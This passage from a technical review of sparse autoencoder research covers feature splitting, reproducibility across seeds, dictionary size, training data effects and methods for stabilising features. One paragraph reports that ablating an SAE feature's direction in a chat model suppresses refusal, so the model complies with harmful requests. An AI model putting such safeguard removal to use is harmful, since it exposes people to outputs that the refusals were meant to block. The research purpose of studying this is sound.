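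Rewritten features have to be swapped. Leask and colleagues link two features if their cosine exceeds the threshold, then swap each connected group as a whole. Some groups consist of one broad feature and the narrow ones it splits into. In others, one feature of the large SAE is linked to several features of the small one, as if it combined them. Swaps almost always reduced the number of active features. Their effect on the error is less clear, because Leask and colleagues report an average improvement over four doublings of the dictionary but also say that swaps generally raised the error. They could move step by step from an SAE with 768 features to one with 12,288 by adding the new features and then swapping the rest.

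A sparsity penalty should produce features that combine others. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can store the six properties and represent a blue square with two features, while a dictionary with nine features can store every combination and represent the same square with only one.

### Breaking features into smaller ones

To test whether large SAEs contain such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used four of them per vector on average. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.

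The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder vectors. Four features would have explained only around 8% of the variance of unrelated random directions, by the estimate used earlier for random dictionaries, or somewhat more after fitting. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five in 73% of 1,000 cases, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts resemble the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing the meta-SAE's decoder vectors with their nearest neighbours from such an SAE, then retraining the encoder, reduced the meta-SAE's reconstruction quality only slightly.

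Leask and colleagues conclude from these results that no single size gives a canonical dictionary. Small dictionaries are incomplete, because larger ones contain new information, and large dictionaries are not atomic, because their features divide into parts. They advise trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. Even then, no one size may be best overall, since in their tests of how well one feature can predict a property of a text, the best size depended on the data set.

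The argument is weaker for atomicity than for completeness. A meta-SAE shows that decoder vectors have common components, but the model being studied does not necessarily build one concept out of others. If the model represents Einstein similarly to other scientists and other Germans, his decoder vector will contain those components even if later layers use "Einstein" as a single unit. The 45% of variance that the meta-SAE leaves unexplained could be what distinguishes Einstein from a combination of those components. Researchers could test between these possibilities by removing the German component from the activations and checking whether the model loses only information about his nationality.

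Canonical features could exist even if no single dictionary size captures them all. One dictionary can be too large for common subjects and too small for rare ones, so the right features may be spread over dictionaries of several sizes. The GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues were also highly reproducible at a fixed size, with 94% of features having a match above 0.7 in another SAE of the same size. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist. The argument that they do is reasonable, but it does not help anyone who works with a particular SAE, because no known test picks the right level of detail for each concept.

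### Why an optimal dictionary splits

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives splitting and absorption from the training objective. The theory covers plain dictionary learning with an L1 penalty, non-negative activations and unit-length decoder vectors. Dorrell asks which dictionaries are locally optimal, meaning that no small change lowers the loss, and makes no assumption about how the data were generated.

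The resulting condition relates the angle between two features to the inputs on which they are active. Let $m_2$ be the mean activation of feature 2, and suppose that feature 2 is sometimes off. For two features, the condition requires

$$-\cos\theta_{12} \in \left[\,\min_{z_1 = 0}\left(\frac{z_2}{m_2} - 1\right),\ \max_{z_1 = 0}\left(\frac{z_2}{m_2} - 1\right)\right],$$

where both limits cover only inputs on which feature 1 is off. Two rare, independent features meet the condition easily. While feature 1 is off, feature 2 is sometimes off as well, which gives −1, and sometimes at more than twice its mean, which gives more than 1. The interval then includes every possible cosine.

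Suppose feature 1 represents dogs and feature 2 represents labradors. On inputs without a dog, the labrador feature is always off, so the interval shrinks to the single value −1. The condition then holds only if the cosine is 1, which would make the two features identical. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains a feature that is active only when another feature is active.

The rewriting used earlier for music and jazz shows how the loss falls. For a small positive $\varepsilon$,

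$$z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 = (z_1 - \varepsilon z_2)\,a_1 + z_2\,(a_2 + \varepsilon a_1).$$

The reconstruction stays the same. The new labrador vector has a length of about $1 + \varepsilon\cos\theta_{12}$, and scaling it back to 1 raises the labrador activation by the same factor. The sum of the activations changes by

$$-\varepsilon z_2\,(1 - \cos\theta_{12}),$$

a saving unless the two directions coincide. The step is possible because the dog feature is active on every labrador and can give up a little of its activation. For independent features, the same step would push feature 1 below zero on inputs where only feature 2 is active.

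Splitting and absorption both remove the overlap between a general dog feature and the features for specific breeds. Splitting replaces the general feature with one for each breed. Absorption keeps a general feature, but it no longer activates on labradors, which have their own feature, and represents only dogs whose breed has none. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting.

Features can keep splitting as the dictionary grows, because replacing two features that are active on a data point and have different directions with a single feature pointing toward that point lowers the loss, as in the "lion" example. If the dictionary is large enough, one optimal solution has a separate feature for every data point. Fewer features are enough if many points lie on the same ray from the decoder bias, and adding features stops helping once every reconstruction error has length at most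 $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty. With activations from billions of tokens, splitting could probably continue in dictionaries far larger than any in use.

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2. On the kind of web text used for training, none of the 14 million ordered pairs formed by 3,700 sufficiently active features violated it. On French or German Wikipedia and on code, some pairs did violate it, and these tended to be hierarchical. On French text, for example, a feature for French loan words was active whenever a grammatical feature for "as" or "like" was. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and the proof does not cover TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. In a TopK SAE, however, absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another feature, which probably creates a similar pressure.

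For these reasons, a split is weak evidence about how the studied model organises its concepts. The objective favours separate features for base64 digits and base64 letters even if the model also has a general base64 direction. The split does show that the activations for digits and letters point in different directions, since activations on a single ray would need only one feature. A researcher could test whether the model uses a general base64 concept by changing the activations along the small SAE's base64 direction and observing the output.

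Some frequently active features show the same effect in a simpler form. Sun and colleagues (2025), whose work Dorrell discusses, found that such features in SAEs for Gemma 2 come in pairs with opposite decoder vectors, and that the pairs disappear when activations are allowed to be negative. Dorrell proves for one-dimensional data that a variable gets two opposite features if it is active on more than half of the inputs and one feature otherwise. The pair results from the requirement that activations be non-negative, so counting it as two concepts would be a mistake.

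### Agreement between seeds in larger dictionaries

Dictionary size also affects how well two runs of the same size agree. On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that the fraction of shared features fell as they increased the number of features. Gerasimov and colleagues varied dictionary size on three models and got mixed results. Each cell of the table gives the shares for 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 features, in that order.

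| Studied model and layer | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9%, 16.1%, 8.8% | 33.9%, 35.6%, 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0%, 6.6%, 5.1% | 44.7%, 44.0%, 43.2% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1%, 3.5%, 4.0% | 48.4%, 47.0%, 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 13.6%, 10.9%, 4.9% | 42.1%, 55.8%, 63.4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2%, 9.6%, 46.8% | 51.3%, 56.9%, 31.6% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 6.4%, 7.7%, 11.4% | 46.1%, 52.7%, 45.6% |
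| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2%, 2.7%, 2.1% | 65.3%, 64.7%, 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3%, 1.2%, 2.4% | 56.3%, 54.8%, 48.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5%, 0.8%, 2.0% | 68.1%, 62.9%, 50.9% |

From the smallest to the largest dictionary, the stable share falls in seven of the nine settings, which supports Paulo and Belrose. But the unstable share also falls in four settings, and at layer 4 of GPT-2 and Pythia, larger dictionaries are more reproducible by both measures. The smallest dictionaries may have had too few features for those layers. Dead features may explain the jump to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia.

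The number of stable features can grow even when their share falls. At layer 7 of GPT-2, about 7,300 features (44.7%) recur in nearly every run with a dictionary of 16,384, compared with about 28,300 (43.2%) with a dictionary of 65,536, almost four times as many. Some of this increase may come from near-copies, because nearest-neighbour matching can pair them all with the same feature. Paulo and Belrose used a stricter matching rule, which may be one reason they found a clearer decline.

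A larger dictionary apparently makes features of moderate frequency reproducible, but not the rarest ones. In their synthetic-data experiment with 400,000 known features, Song and colleagues also varied the size of the SAE from 80 to 10,000 features. In the two smallest SAEs, with 80 and 160 features, more frequent features were only slightly more reproducible than rare ones. With 10,000 features, reproducibility rose with frequency over a wide range.

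### Agreement between seeds with more active features

Increasing $k$ has a more consistent effect. In the GPT-2 comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable TopK features from 5.3% to 11.8%. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap at higher $k$. A likely reason is that more active features allow more ways to write the same vector. In the earlier three-feature dictionary, for example, codes were unique at $k = 1$ but not at $k = 2$.

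Lim and colleagues tested much higher values on Pythia-70M, with 8,192 features and a billion training tokens. They counted a feature as live if it fired at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens.

| $k$ | Live features | Stable features (share of all) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

Dead features explain only part of the collapse at $k = 256$, because even among live features only about 16% are stable, compared with roughly 60–65% at the two lower settings. The live features are also hardly sparse. There are about 1,750 of them and 256 are active on each token, so each is active on about 15% of tokens on average. The theory guarantees a unique code only under the spark condition, which requires any $2k$ features to be linearly independent. The activations have 512 dimensions, so 256 is the highest $k$ at which this is possible.

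Setting $k$ too low can make an SAE recover the true features less accurately. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 40 features and $k$ between 2 and 16 on synthetic data with 40 known features, eight of them active in each sample. Similarity to the true dictionary peaked at $k = 8$. It fell sharply below that value, where an SAE has to merge or omit true features, and more slowly above it. Song and colleagues therefore advise setting $k$ to about 1.2 to 1.5 times the likely true value.

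This advice rests on a small experiment. The data had only eight dimensions, where a random direction already has a best match of about 0.7 among 40 random features, and any eight independent features can reproduce any vector exactly. The experiment also measured recovery of the true features rather than agreement between seeds. These can differ, and Song and colleagues warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction may mean that every run has found the same incomplete dictionary. On Pythia-160M, their most consistent TopK setting was the lowest $k$ they tried, so a researcher who tuned only for agreement might set $k$ too low.

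These sweeps also provide evidence on whether absorption causes seed dependence. Paulo and Belrose argue that it is not the main cause, because earlier work found more absorption with fewer active features and with longer training, and both changes increase the overlap between seeds. Only dictionary size fits the hypothesis, since larger dictionaries have more absorption and less overlap. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own SAEs, but those take MLP outputs as input, and the available test was designed mostly for the residual stream.

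### Several sizes in one dictionary

Matryoshka SAEs address the size problem by training nested dictionaries of several sizes together. If $\hat{h}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, the reconstruction loss is

$$\sum_{m \in \{m_1, m_2, \dots, F\}} \lVert h - \hat{h}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2.$$

The first block has to reconstruct every input on its own, so it tends to learn general features and leave narrow ones to later blocks. The nested loss also increases the penalty for absorption. Suppose the first block contains the "starts with L" feature and a later block contains "lion". If the general feature is active on "lion", the first block reconstructs $a$ and misses only $b$, a squared error of 1. If the "lion" feature has absorbed it, the first block reconstructs nothing and the error is 2. This extra penalty doesn't apply when both features are in the same block.

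This design does not by itself make features more reproducible. In Song and colleagues' comparison of SAE variants, the Matryoshka SAE, which used the BatchTopK rule, had a clearly lower PW-MCC than the ordinary BatchTopK SAE on both models. PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, so the general features in the first block could still be more reproducible than the narrow ones outside it.

HierarchicalTopK, which nests $k$ instead of the dictionary size, was more stable than TopK on GPT-2. However, the two comparisons used different models and scores, so they do not show that nesting $k$ is the better design.

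## The effect of training data and training length

Most SAE training streams activations from the studied model and uses each activation once. Training on $N$ activations in batches of size $B$ takes $N/B$ weight updates, so ten times the data also means ten times the updates. Better agreement after a longer run could therefore come from the new data or the extra updates. The source of the text is a third variable, because it determines which concepts occur and how often.

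### The amount of data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used three language models, four SAE variants and a corpus of web text. Each time the training program refilled its store of activations, it kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of them for the smaller budgets and all of them for the reference.

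BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million activations from Gemma 2 2B reconstructed activations almost as well as those trained on 500 million. On a common fidelity score, they were on average 0.007 lower, and SAEs trained on 50 million were 0.002 lower. The score is 1 if the model predicts text as well from the reconstructions as from its own activations, and 0 if it does no better than with the activations set to zero.

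The features needed far more training data. The table compares each smaller SAE with its reference and gives results for 5, 25 and 50 million activations, in that order. Counterpart agreement requires only that the encoder and decoder matchings pick the same partner, without the 0.7 threshold used in the test for shared features.

| Studied model | SAE variant | Counterpart agreement | Shared features |
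|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 66.6%, 80.2%, 83.5% | 2.2%, 16.9%, 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 76.2%, 83.1%, 85.3% | 28.4%, 41.1%, 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 66.1%, 81.1%, 84.7% | 1.1%, 8.8%, 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 69.9%, 79.5%, 82.5% | 18.6%, 25.2%, 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 47.2%, 64.9%, 69.4% | 1.7%, 8.4%, 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 73.9%, 78.1%, 79.9% | 23.5%, 29.1%, 32.2% |

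Counterpart agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. Many implementations start training with encoder vectors that equal the decoder vectors. At that point the two matchings are the same calculation, so they agree on every feature even if the dictionaries are unrelated. Some of the 66.6% agreement for Gemma may therefore arise only because the encoder vectors still resemble the decoder vectors of the same SAE. Ghosh and colleagues describe a pair that both matchings selected although its average cosine similarity was below 0.2. In another pair, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature in the small SAE responded to medical words and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. Only the pair with a similarity above 0.8 had the same meaning in both SAEs, namely comparatives followed by "than" or "as".

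The SAEs in this experiment very probably started from the same initial weights. In two of the three example pairs, both features have the same index (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). With independent initial weights and 16,384 features, the probability of at least two matches among three pairs is about one in 90 million. Shared initial weights should increase agreement, so SAEs with different seeds would probably share even fewer features than the table shows.

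Dead features may also explain part of the high scores for ReLU. A feature that never fires keeps roughly its initial vectors, so if it is dead in both SAEs, it counts as shared. The results at other thresholds fit this explanation. For Qwen3-8B with 5 million activations, about a third of the features in each variant pass a threshold of 0.3. Of these, 56% also pass 0.7 in the ReLU SAE, compared with 3% in the BatchTopK SAE. The ReLU SAE seems to contain a group of features that are nearly identical in the two runs, as unchanged features would be. Recomputing the scores without dead features would test this.

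A second reference SAE, trained on 500 million activations with another seed, would make the table easier to interpret. If the two references shared only 30% of their features, the 28.9% for Gemma would mean that 50 million activations are almost enough. If they shared 60%, much of the disagreement would come from training on fewer activations.

The experiment also doesn't fully separate the amount of data from training length. Ghosh and colleagues state that they fixed the number of updates across budgets, but also that they used each selected activation once, in batches of 2,048. These statements conflict, because using each activation once would give about 2,400 updates for 5 million activations and about 244,000 for 500 million. The smallest runs would then have ended before the sparsity settings finished their 5,000-update warm-up, so some of the low agreement between these runs may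 reflect unfinished training rather than a shortage of data.

### When less data should give the same features

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limit of unlimited data. Let $D_{1,N}$ be the matrix of unit-length decoder vectors from an SAE trained on $N$ activations, and $D_{q,N}$ the matrix from one trained on a random fraction $q$ of them. For every fixed $q > 0$,

$$\min_{P}\ \lVert D_{q,N} - D_{1,N}P \rVert_F \to 0 \quad \text{in probability as } N \to \infty,$$

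where $P$ ranges over all reorderings of the features. The same holds for the encoder vectors. The proof uses four assumptions:

- Both runs have the same objective, including architecture, preprocessing and loss weights.
- The average loss on the sample converges to the expected loss on the whole distribution, uniformly over all possible weights.
- Training comes ever closer to the lowest possible loss on its sample as the sample grows.
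- All weights that minimise the expected loss give the same features up to order, and clearly different features have a clearly higher loss.

Let $R$ be the expected loss and $R^*$ its minimum. Let $a_N$ be the largest gap between sample loss and expected loss, and $\eta_N$ the distance at which training stops above the minimum on its sample. The weights $\hat\theta$ at the end of training then satisfy

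$$R(\hat\theta) \le R^* + 2a_N + \eta_N.$$

The second assumption makes $a_N$ go to zero, and the third does the same for $\eta_N$. Both SAEs therefore approach the minimum loss, where the fourth assumption allows only one set of features.

The argument applies whatever makes the two runs differ, so if its assumptions held, SAEs with different seeds would also converge to the same dictionary. Persistent disagreement between seeds therefore means that training stops at poor solutions, that the best solution isn't unique, or that the samples are still too small. The theorem doesn't specify how large $N$ has to be, so it doesn't imply agreement at any particular value of $N$.

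### Longer training

Liu provides the clearest evidence on training length, from a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss settled by epoch 20, when dictionaries from different seeds were still no more similar to each other than the random-dictionary baseline. Their similarity then kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Because each epoch is a pass over the same data, this increase in reproducibility came from the extra updates alone.

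Slow convergence can also distort comparisons between settings. On Pythia-410M, dictionaries appeared to become unstable above a certain size relative to the effective rank of the activations. With enough training this limit disappeared, and dictionaries from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank all reached similar multiples of the random baseline. Other studies usually train every dictionary size on the same number of tokens, so some of the size effects they report might shrink with longer training.

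Fresh data may matter less than the usual practice of streaming it suggests. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, found that SAE quality depends mainly on the number of distinct activations, and that adding more helps little beyond a fairly small number. Training repeatedly on the same stored activations preserved reconstruction and interpretability for several models and SAE variants. However, these scores can plateau long before the features stabilize, so the result doesn't establish that repeated data is also good enough for reproducibility. A researcher could test this by training SAEs with several seeds on 50 million activations repeated ten times and on 500 million used once, which would vary the number of distinct activations while keeping the number of updates equal.

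Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell early in training and then levelled off near 8%. The share of stable features kept growing, though ever more slowly, so longer training mostly turned features of intermediate reproducibility into stable ones. The unstable share was already 8–10% after a billion tokens, and training ten times longer, to about 1.2 million updates, changed it little.

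Data and updates grew together in this experiment, and increasing both did not remove the unstable features. This is hard to explain by insufficient training, but it would be expected if several different dictionaries fit the activations about equally well. Paulo and Belrose measured 42% overlap after 8 billion tokens, which also suggests that long training is not enough to remove unstable features. The plateau was measured in a single layer of a small model, and other models could level off at a higher or lower value.

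Longer training is therefore worthwhile until the unstable share levels off. After that, further training uses a lot of compute for a small gain, and reducing the remaining instability requires a different training method.

### The order of the data

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues kept the data order fixed in their seed experiments, so they changed fewer things between runs than a typical replication would. A laboratory that repeats someone else's work with its own data pipeline will usually change the data order as well as the initial weights, and often the sample.

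A fixed data order probably makes the results look more reproducible. If the first few thousand batches happen to contain many legal documents, every run is pushed towards legal features early in training. If the data were shuffled independently for each run, such accidents would differ between runs. The published overlaps are therefore probably higher than an independent laboratory would find.

It is unclear how much lower the overlap would be. A direct test would start several SAEs from identical weights and shuffle the data differently for each. The archetypal SAEs discussed earlier are weak evidence that data order has little effect, since those with a shared initial decoder remained similar throughout training. But their decoder vectors can only be averages of fixed reference points, which may make them unusually insensitive to the data. In the comparison of data budgets, by contrast,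 SAEs that probably had the same initial weights still ended up with mostly different features, although the amount of data differed as well as the sample.

### The source of the data

Changing the corpus seems to alter a dictionary more than changing the seed. The table shows how many features had a close match when SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 were compared. The baseline was a TopK SAE with 12,288 features and 16 active per token. The training text was OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, except in the last row. The nearest decoder vector counted as a match if it was similar enough.

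| What differs | Features with a match |
|---|---|
| Seed | 55% |
| SAE variant (TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU) | 54–60% |
| Number of active features (16, 32 or 64) | 43–56% |
| Dictionary size (3,072 or 6,144 instead of 12,288) | 73–89% of the smaller dictionary, 26–39% of the larger |
| Training corpus | 6–29% |

The match rate was lower when the corpora differed more. It was 29% for the Pile and RedPajama, both mixed collections, and 6% for RedPajama and TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The SAEs in these comparisons appear to have shared a seed, and so probably their initial weights, which makes their low agreement more striking. The order of the other rows is less certain. SAEs of different variants or sparsity levels also seem to have shared a seed, which may have raised their match rates, and the comparisons involve very few seeds.

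Dictionaries trained on different corpora can share few features and still reconstruct most of the variance in activations on each other's text. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two ReLU SAEs with 32,768 features on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. One used 400 million tokens of the Pile, and the other used 400 million tokens of conversations between people and chatbots. Each SAE explained about 81% of the variance on its own kind of text and 74–75% on the other kind, where it also used more active features.

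The difference was much larger for refusal, which matters for safety. Earlier work had found a refusal direction, along which a chat model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. Kissane and colleagues estimated this direction from 64 pairs of requests and tried to rebuild it from a few features of each SAE. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to approximate it better than a single feature of the chat SAE did. The chat SAE's most important features were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest feature in the Pile SAE responded more broadly to mentions of harm, such as the word "bomb".

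This difference also affected how well the features could be used to suppress refusal. Removing the best chat feature's direction from the activations made the model comply with harmful requests slightly more often than removing the refusal direction did. The best Pile feature was less effective. Someone who had only the Pile SAE might have concluded that the model has no simple representation of refusal, when the SAE had just not been trained on suitable text.

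Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE for each combination of model and corpus, so part of the gap could come from the seed. Two further results make the seed unlikely to be the main explanation. An SAE trained only on the users' requests, about 100 million tokens, also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE did. So did an SAE trained on chat text with activations from the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. For this task, using chat text mattered more than using activations from the chat model.

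The likely reason is that harmful requests are rare in the Pile, so an SAE with a limited number of features gains little by reserving one for them. The recovery theorem of Peng and colleagues supports the same expectation, because the corpus determines both how common a feature is and how much the dictionary has to leave out. Refusal is more common in chat data and other subjects are rarer, so two SAEs can each be close to optimal for their own corpus and still contain different features.

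Researchers can use this dependence deliberately. Kissane and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues (2024), who got an SAE to learn more features about bioweapons by adding synthetic text on that subject to the training mix. Others train SAEs on text that the studied model generates, which avoids the choice of an outside corpus.

Even within one corpus, the choice of activations affects the trained SAE. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. For Gemma with 5 million activations, the vectors chosen by farthest-point sampling were on average 29% longer than those in the full stream, while random samples matched the stream. SAEs trained on the farthest-point samples reconstructed activations less well, but their features scored higher on automatic interpretability in 79% of the comparisons.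 Selecting activations for variety therefore effectively changes the corpus, even when the text stays the same.

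## Training methods that make features more reproducible

Some features remain unstable even after longer training, so researchers have also changed how they train SAEs. Most of their methods constrain something that ordinary training leaves free, such as the directions of decoder vectors.

Agreement between runs is not enough to judge these methods. If every run used the same frozen random decoder vectors and trained only the encoder, all the dictionaries would be identical and their PW-MCC would be 1. Measuring reconstruction might not reveal the problem either, since SAEs with frozen random decoders can still reconstruct fairly well. Judging a stabilising method therefore also requires evidence that its features are closer to the known features of synthetic data or work better in practical tasks.

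### Decoder vectors built from data

The archetypal SAE restricts decoder vectors to weighted averages of activations. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, developed it for vision models. Let the rows of $A$ be activation vectors and the rows of $D$ the decoder vectors. Then

$$D = WA, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1.$$

This rules out directions unrelated to the data. If the only activations were $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, a decoder vector could be $(0.25, 0.75)$ but never $(1, -1)$.

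With hundreds of millions of activations, $W$ would be far too large, so Fel and colleagues replace $A$ with a matrix $C$ of 32,000 cluster centres, which stays fixed during training. Cluster centres don't reach the outermost activations, and a relaxed variant makes up for this with a small correction:

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad \lVert \Lambda \rVert_2^2 \le \delta.$$

On DINOv2, with dictionaries of 2,000 features, the relaxed variant had a mean matched cosine of 0.927 over four runs, compared with 0.542 for TopK. Explained variance was almost the same, at 89.3% and 89.5%.

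The constraint alone is unlikely to produce this agreement, because 32,000 centres in 768 dimensions still allow a huge number of different dictionaries. The shared initial decoder described earlier is a likelier source. In the published pseudocode, it comes from initialising $W$ as the identity matrix. Brzozowski and Chung tested archetypal SAEs with random starting points, and also ordinary TopK SAEs that started from the cluster centres without the archetypal constraint.

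| SAE | DINOv2: distance between runs | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia-160M: distance between runs | Pythia-160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal, constraint removed | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| TopK, started from cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

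Removing the constraint made the dictionaries more similar and improved reconstruction, with the same result as ordinary TopK SAEs given the shared start. In these tests, the shared start therefore produced the gain in agreement, while the constraint caused most of the loss in reconstruction quality, which was largest on the language model. Gerasimov and colleagues also could not get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text activations.

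Starting every run from the same cluster centres is an easy way to get similar dictionaries, but it is a milder version of freezing them. Clustering with another seed would give somewhat different centres, so repeating the clustering with a new seed for each run would show how much of the agreement remains.

The archetypal dictionary's score may also be inflated because its decoder vectors lean towards a common direction, which makes them resemble each other more by chance. Fel and colleagues report a stable rank of 5.9 for this dictionary, compared with 142 for TopK. Stable rank is the total squared length of the decoder vectors divided by their squared length along the main direction, so about 17% of the archetypal dictionary's squared length lies along one direction, compared with less than 1% for TopK. Fel and colleagues see the low rank as a sign of useful structure.

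Fel and colleagues tested whether the features were better as well as more stable. One test measures, for each class, how closely the best-matching decoder vector aligns with an image classifier's weights. With 32,000 features and the loosest relaxation, average alignment was 0.56 on the vision model ConvNeXt, 0.62 on ResNet and 0.50 on ViT, compared with 0.17, 0.31 and 0.29 for TopK. The advantage depends on the settings. With 512 features and the same relaxation, alignment on ConvNeXt was 0.12, below the 0.17 for TopK.

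The other test used synthetic images, each a collage of four objects from a known set of 9 to 20. The SAE had one feature per object, and the score measured how accurately the best feature's activation indicated whether an object was present. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE reached 94% and TopK 81%. TopK did little better than a feature that never fired, which would score between 56% and 80% depending on the number of objects. Both tests are more informative than the stability score. However, cluster centres may already lie close to class directions and objects, so these tests also need a comparison with ordinary SAEs initialised at those centres.

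### Constraints on the encoder

Jedryszek and Crook add the squared size of all weights to the training loss:

$$\lambda_w\left(\lVert W_{\text{enc}} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert_2^2\right).$$

If training holds every decoder vector at length 1, the second term is constant, so the penalty affects only the encoder. A feature whose contribution to reconstruction is too small to offset the penalty shrinks towards zero. The method also uses tied initialisation, in which each feature's encoder and decoder vectors start equal. Without tied initialisation and the fixed decoder length, the penalty had little effect on handwritten digits. Only 2.9% of live features were shared between seeds, compared with the 22.5% mentioned earlier.

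The gain was larger on Pythia-70M. For TopK SAEs, the penalty raised the share of live features that two runs had in common from less than 2% to about 35% and roughly doubled their mean maximum cosine to about 0.7. But most features collapsed, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 alive with $k = 40$, which is a large loss for a researcher who wants broad coverage of the model's concepts.

The penalty raised the number of features shared between runs from at most about 330 to roughly 600, so it did more than delete features that differed between them. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that it works mostly by selecting a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn much the same features, but they did not train one.

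The SAEs trained without the penalty were also a weak baseline. Fewer than 10% of their features had a decoder match above 0.7, compared with 64% in the SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained on the same layer, even though Lim and colleagues required a match in each of two other runs. Lim and colleagues' runs shared the same data order, which may explain part of the difference. The penalty may therefore help much less when the ordinary SAE is well trained.

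Jedryszek and Crook tested the features' usefulness by steering, which means adding a feature's decoder vector to the activations while the model generates text. GPT-5.1 judged whether the text had moved towards the feature's description. Steering succeeded in 6.3% of 900 attempts with the ordinary SAE and 13.0% of 555 with the penalised one. The penalised SAE had fewer attempts because only 185 of its 300 sampled features received a valid description, compared with all 300 from the ordinary SAE. If the features without a description count as failures, the penalised SAE's success rate is 72 in 900, or 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could easily be chance.

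A narrower constraint links each encoder vector to its own decoder vector. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, require the inner product of the two to equal 1 for every feature. Training adjusts a free vector $a_i$ and computes the encoder vector from it:

$$e_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i^{\top} d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\, d_i.$$

Multiplying both sides by $d_i$ gives $e_i^{\top} d_i = 1$. If the biases are zero, an input $s\,d_i$ then gives feature $i$ an activation of exactly $s$, the strength needed to reconstruct that input. In ordinary SAEs, this inner product is near zero for many features, and those features tend to have no match in another dictionary.

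On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the constraint improved reconstruction and reduced dead features from about 20%, in ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features, to almost none. Decoder vectors from different seeds were also more similar throughout training. Brzozowski and Chung attribute this to a smaller set of possible solutions, which is doubtful because the constraint fixes only one of the 2,304 degrees of freedom in each Gemma encoder vector. The drop in dead features is a more likely cause, since dead features lower the average similarity in ordinary SAEs. Comparing only live features would show whether anything else improved.

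*Aligned Training* does not test SAEs on data with known features, but it does test them on a practical task. A classifier learns to predict a person's profession from SAE features, using data in which profession is correlated with gender. Researchers then remove the features representing gender and measure the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. On Pythia, aligned SAEs did better at every sparsity level. On Gemma, ordinary SAEs did slightly better with up to about 110 active features per token, and aligned SAEs did better above that.

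### A fixed order of features

If features came in the same order in every run, feature 37 of one SAE would correspond to feature 37 of another, and its label could carry over without any matching. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend the Matryoshka idea from a few nested blocks to every possible length. If $\hat{h}_{1:\ell}$ is the reconstruction from the first $\ell$ features, the loss is

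$$\sum_{\ell} p_\ell\, \lVert h - \hat{h}_{1:\ell} \rVert_2^2,$$

where $p_\ell$ is the weight given to length $\ell$. Moving a useful feature to a later position raises the loss, which removes the permutation symmetry. PW-MCC already ignores order, however, so the method can improve that score only if it also changes which features the SAE learns.

Wang and colleagues state a theorem that, under the spark condition, the best solution recovers the true features in order of frequency. Their proof does not establish this order, and the order can be wrong. Suppose one feature is active with strength 1 on 60% of inputs, and a perpendicular one with strength 3 on the other 40%. Reconstructing with only the more frequent feature leaves a mean squared error of $0.4 \cdot 9 = 3.6$, while using only the rarer one leaves 0.6, so the best solution has the rarer feature first. The order depends on how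 much each feature contributes to reconstruction, which matches frequency only if typical strengths are similar.

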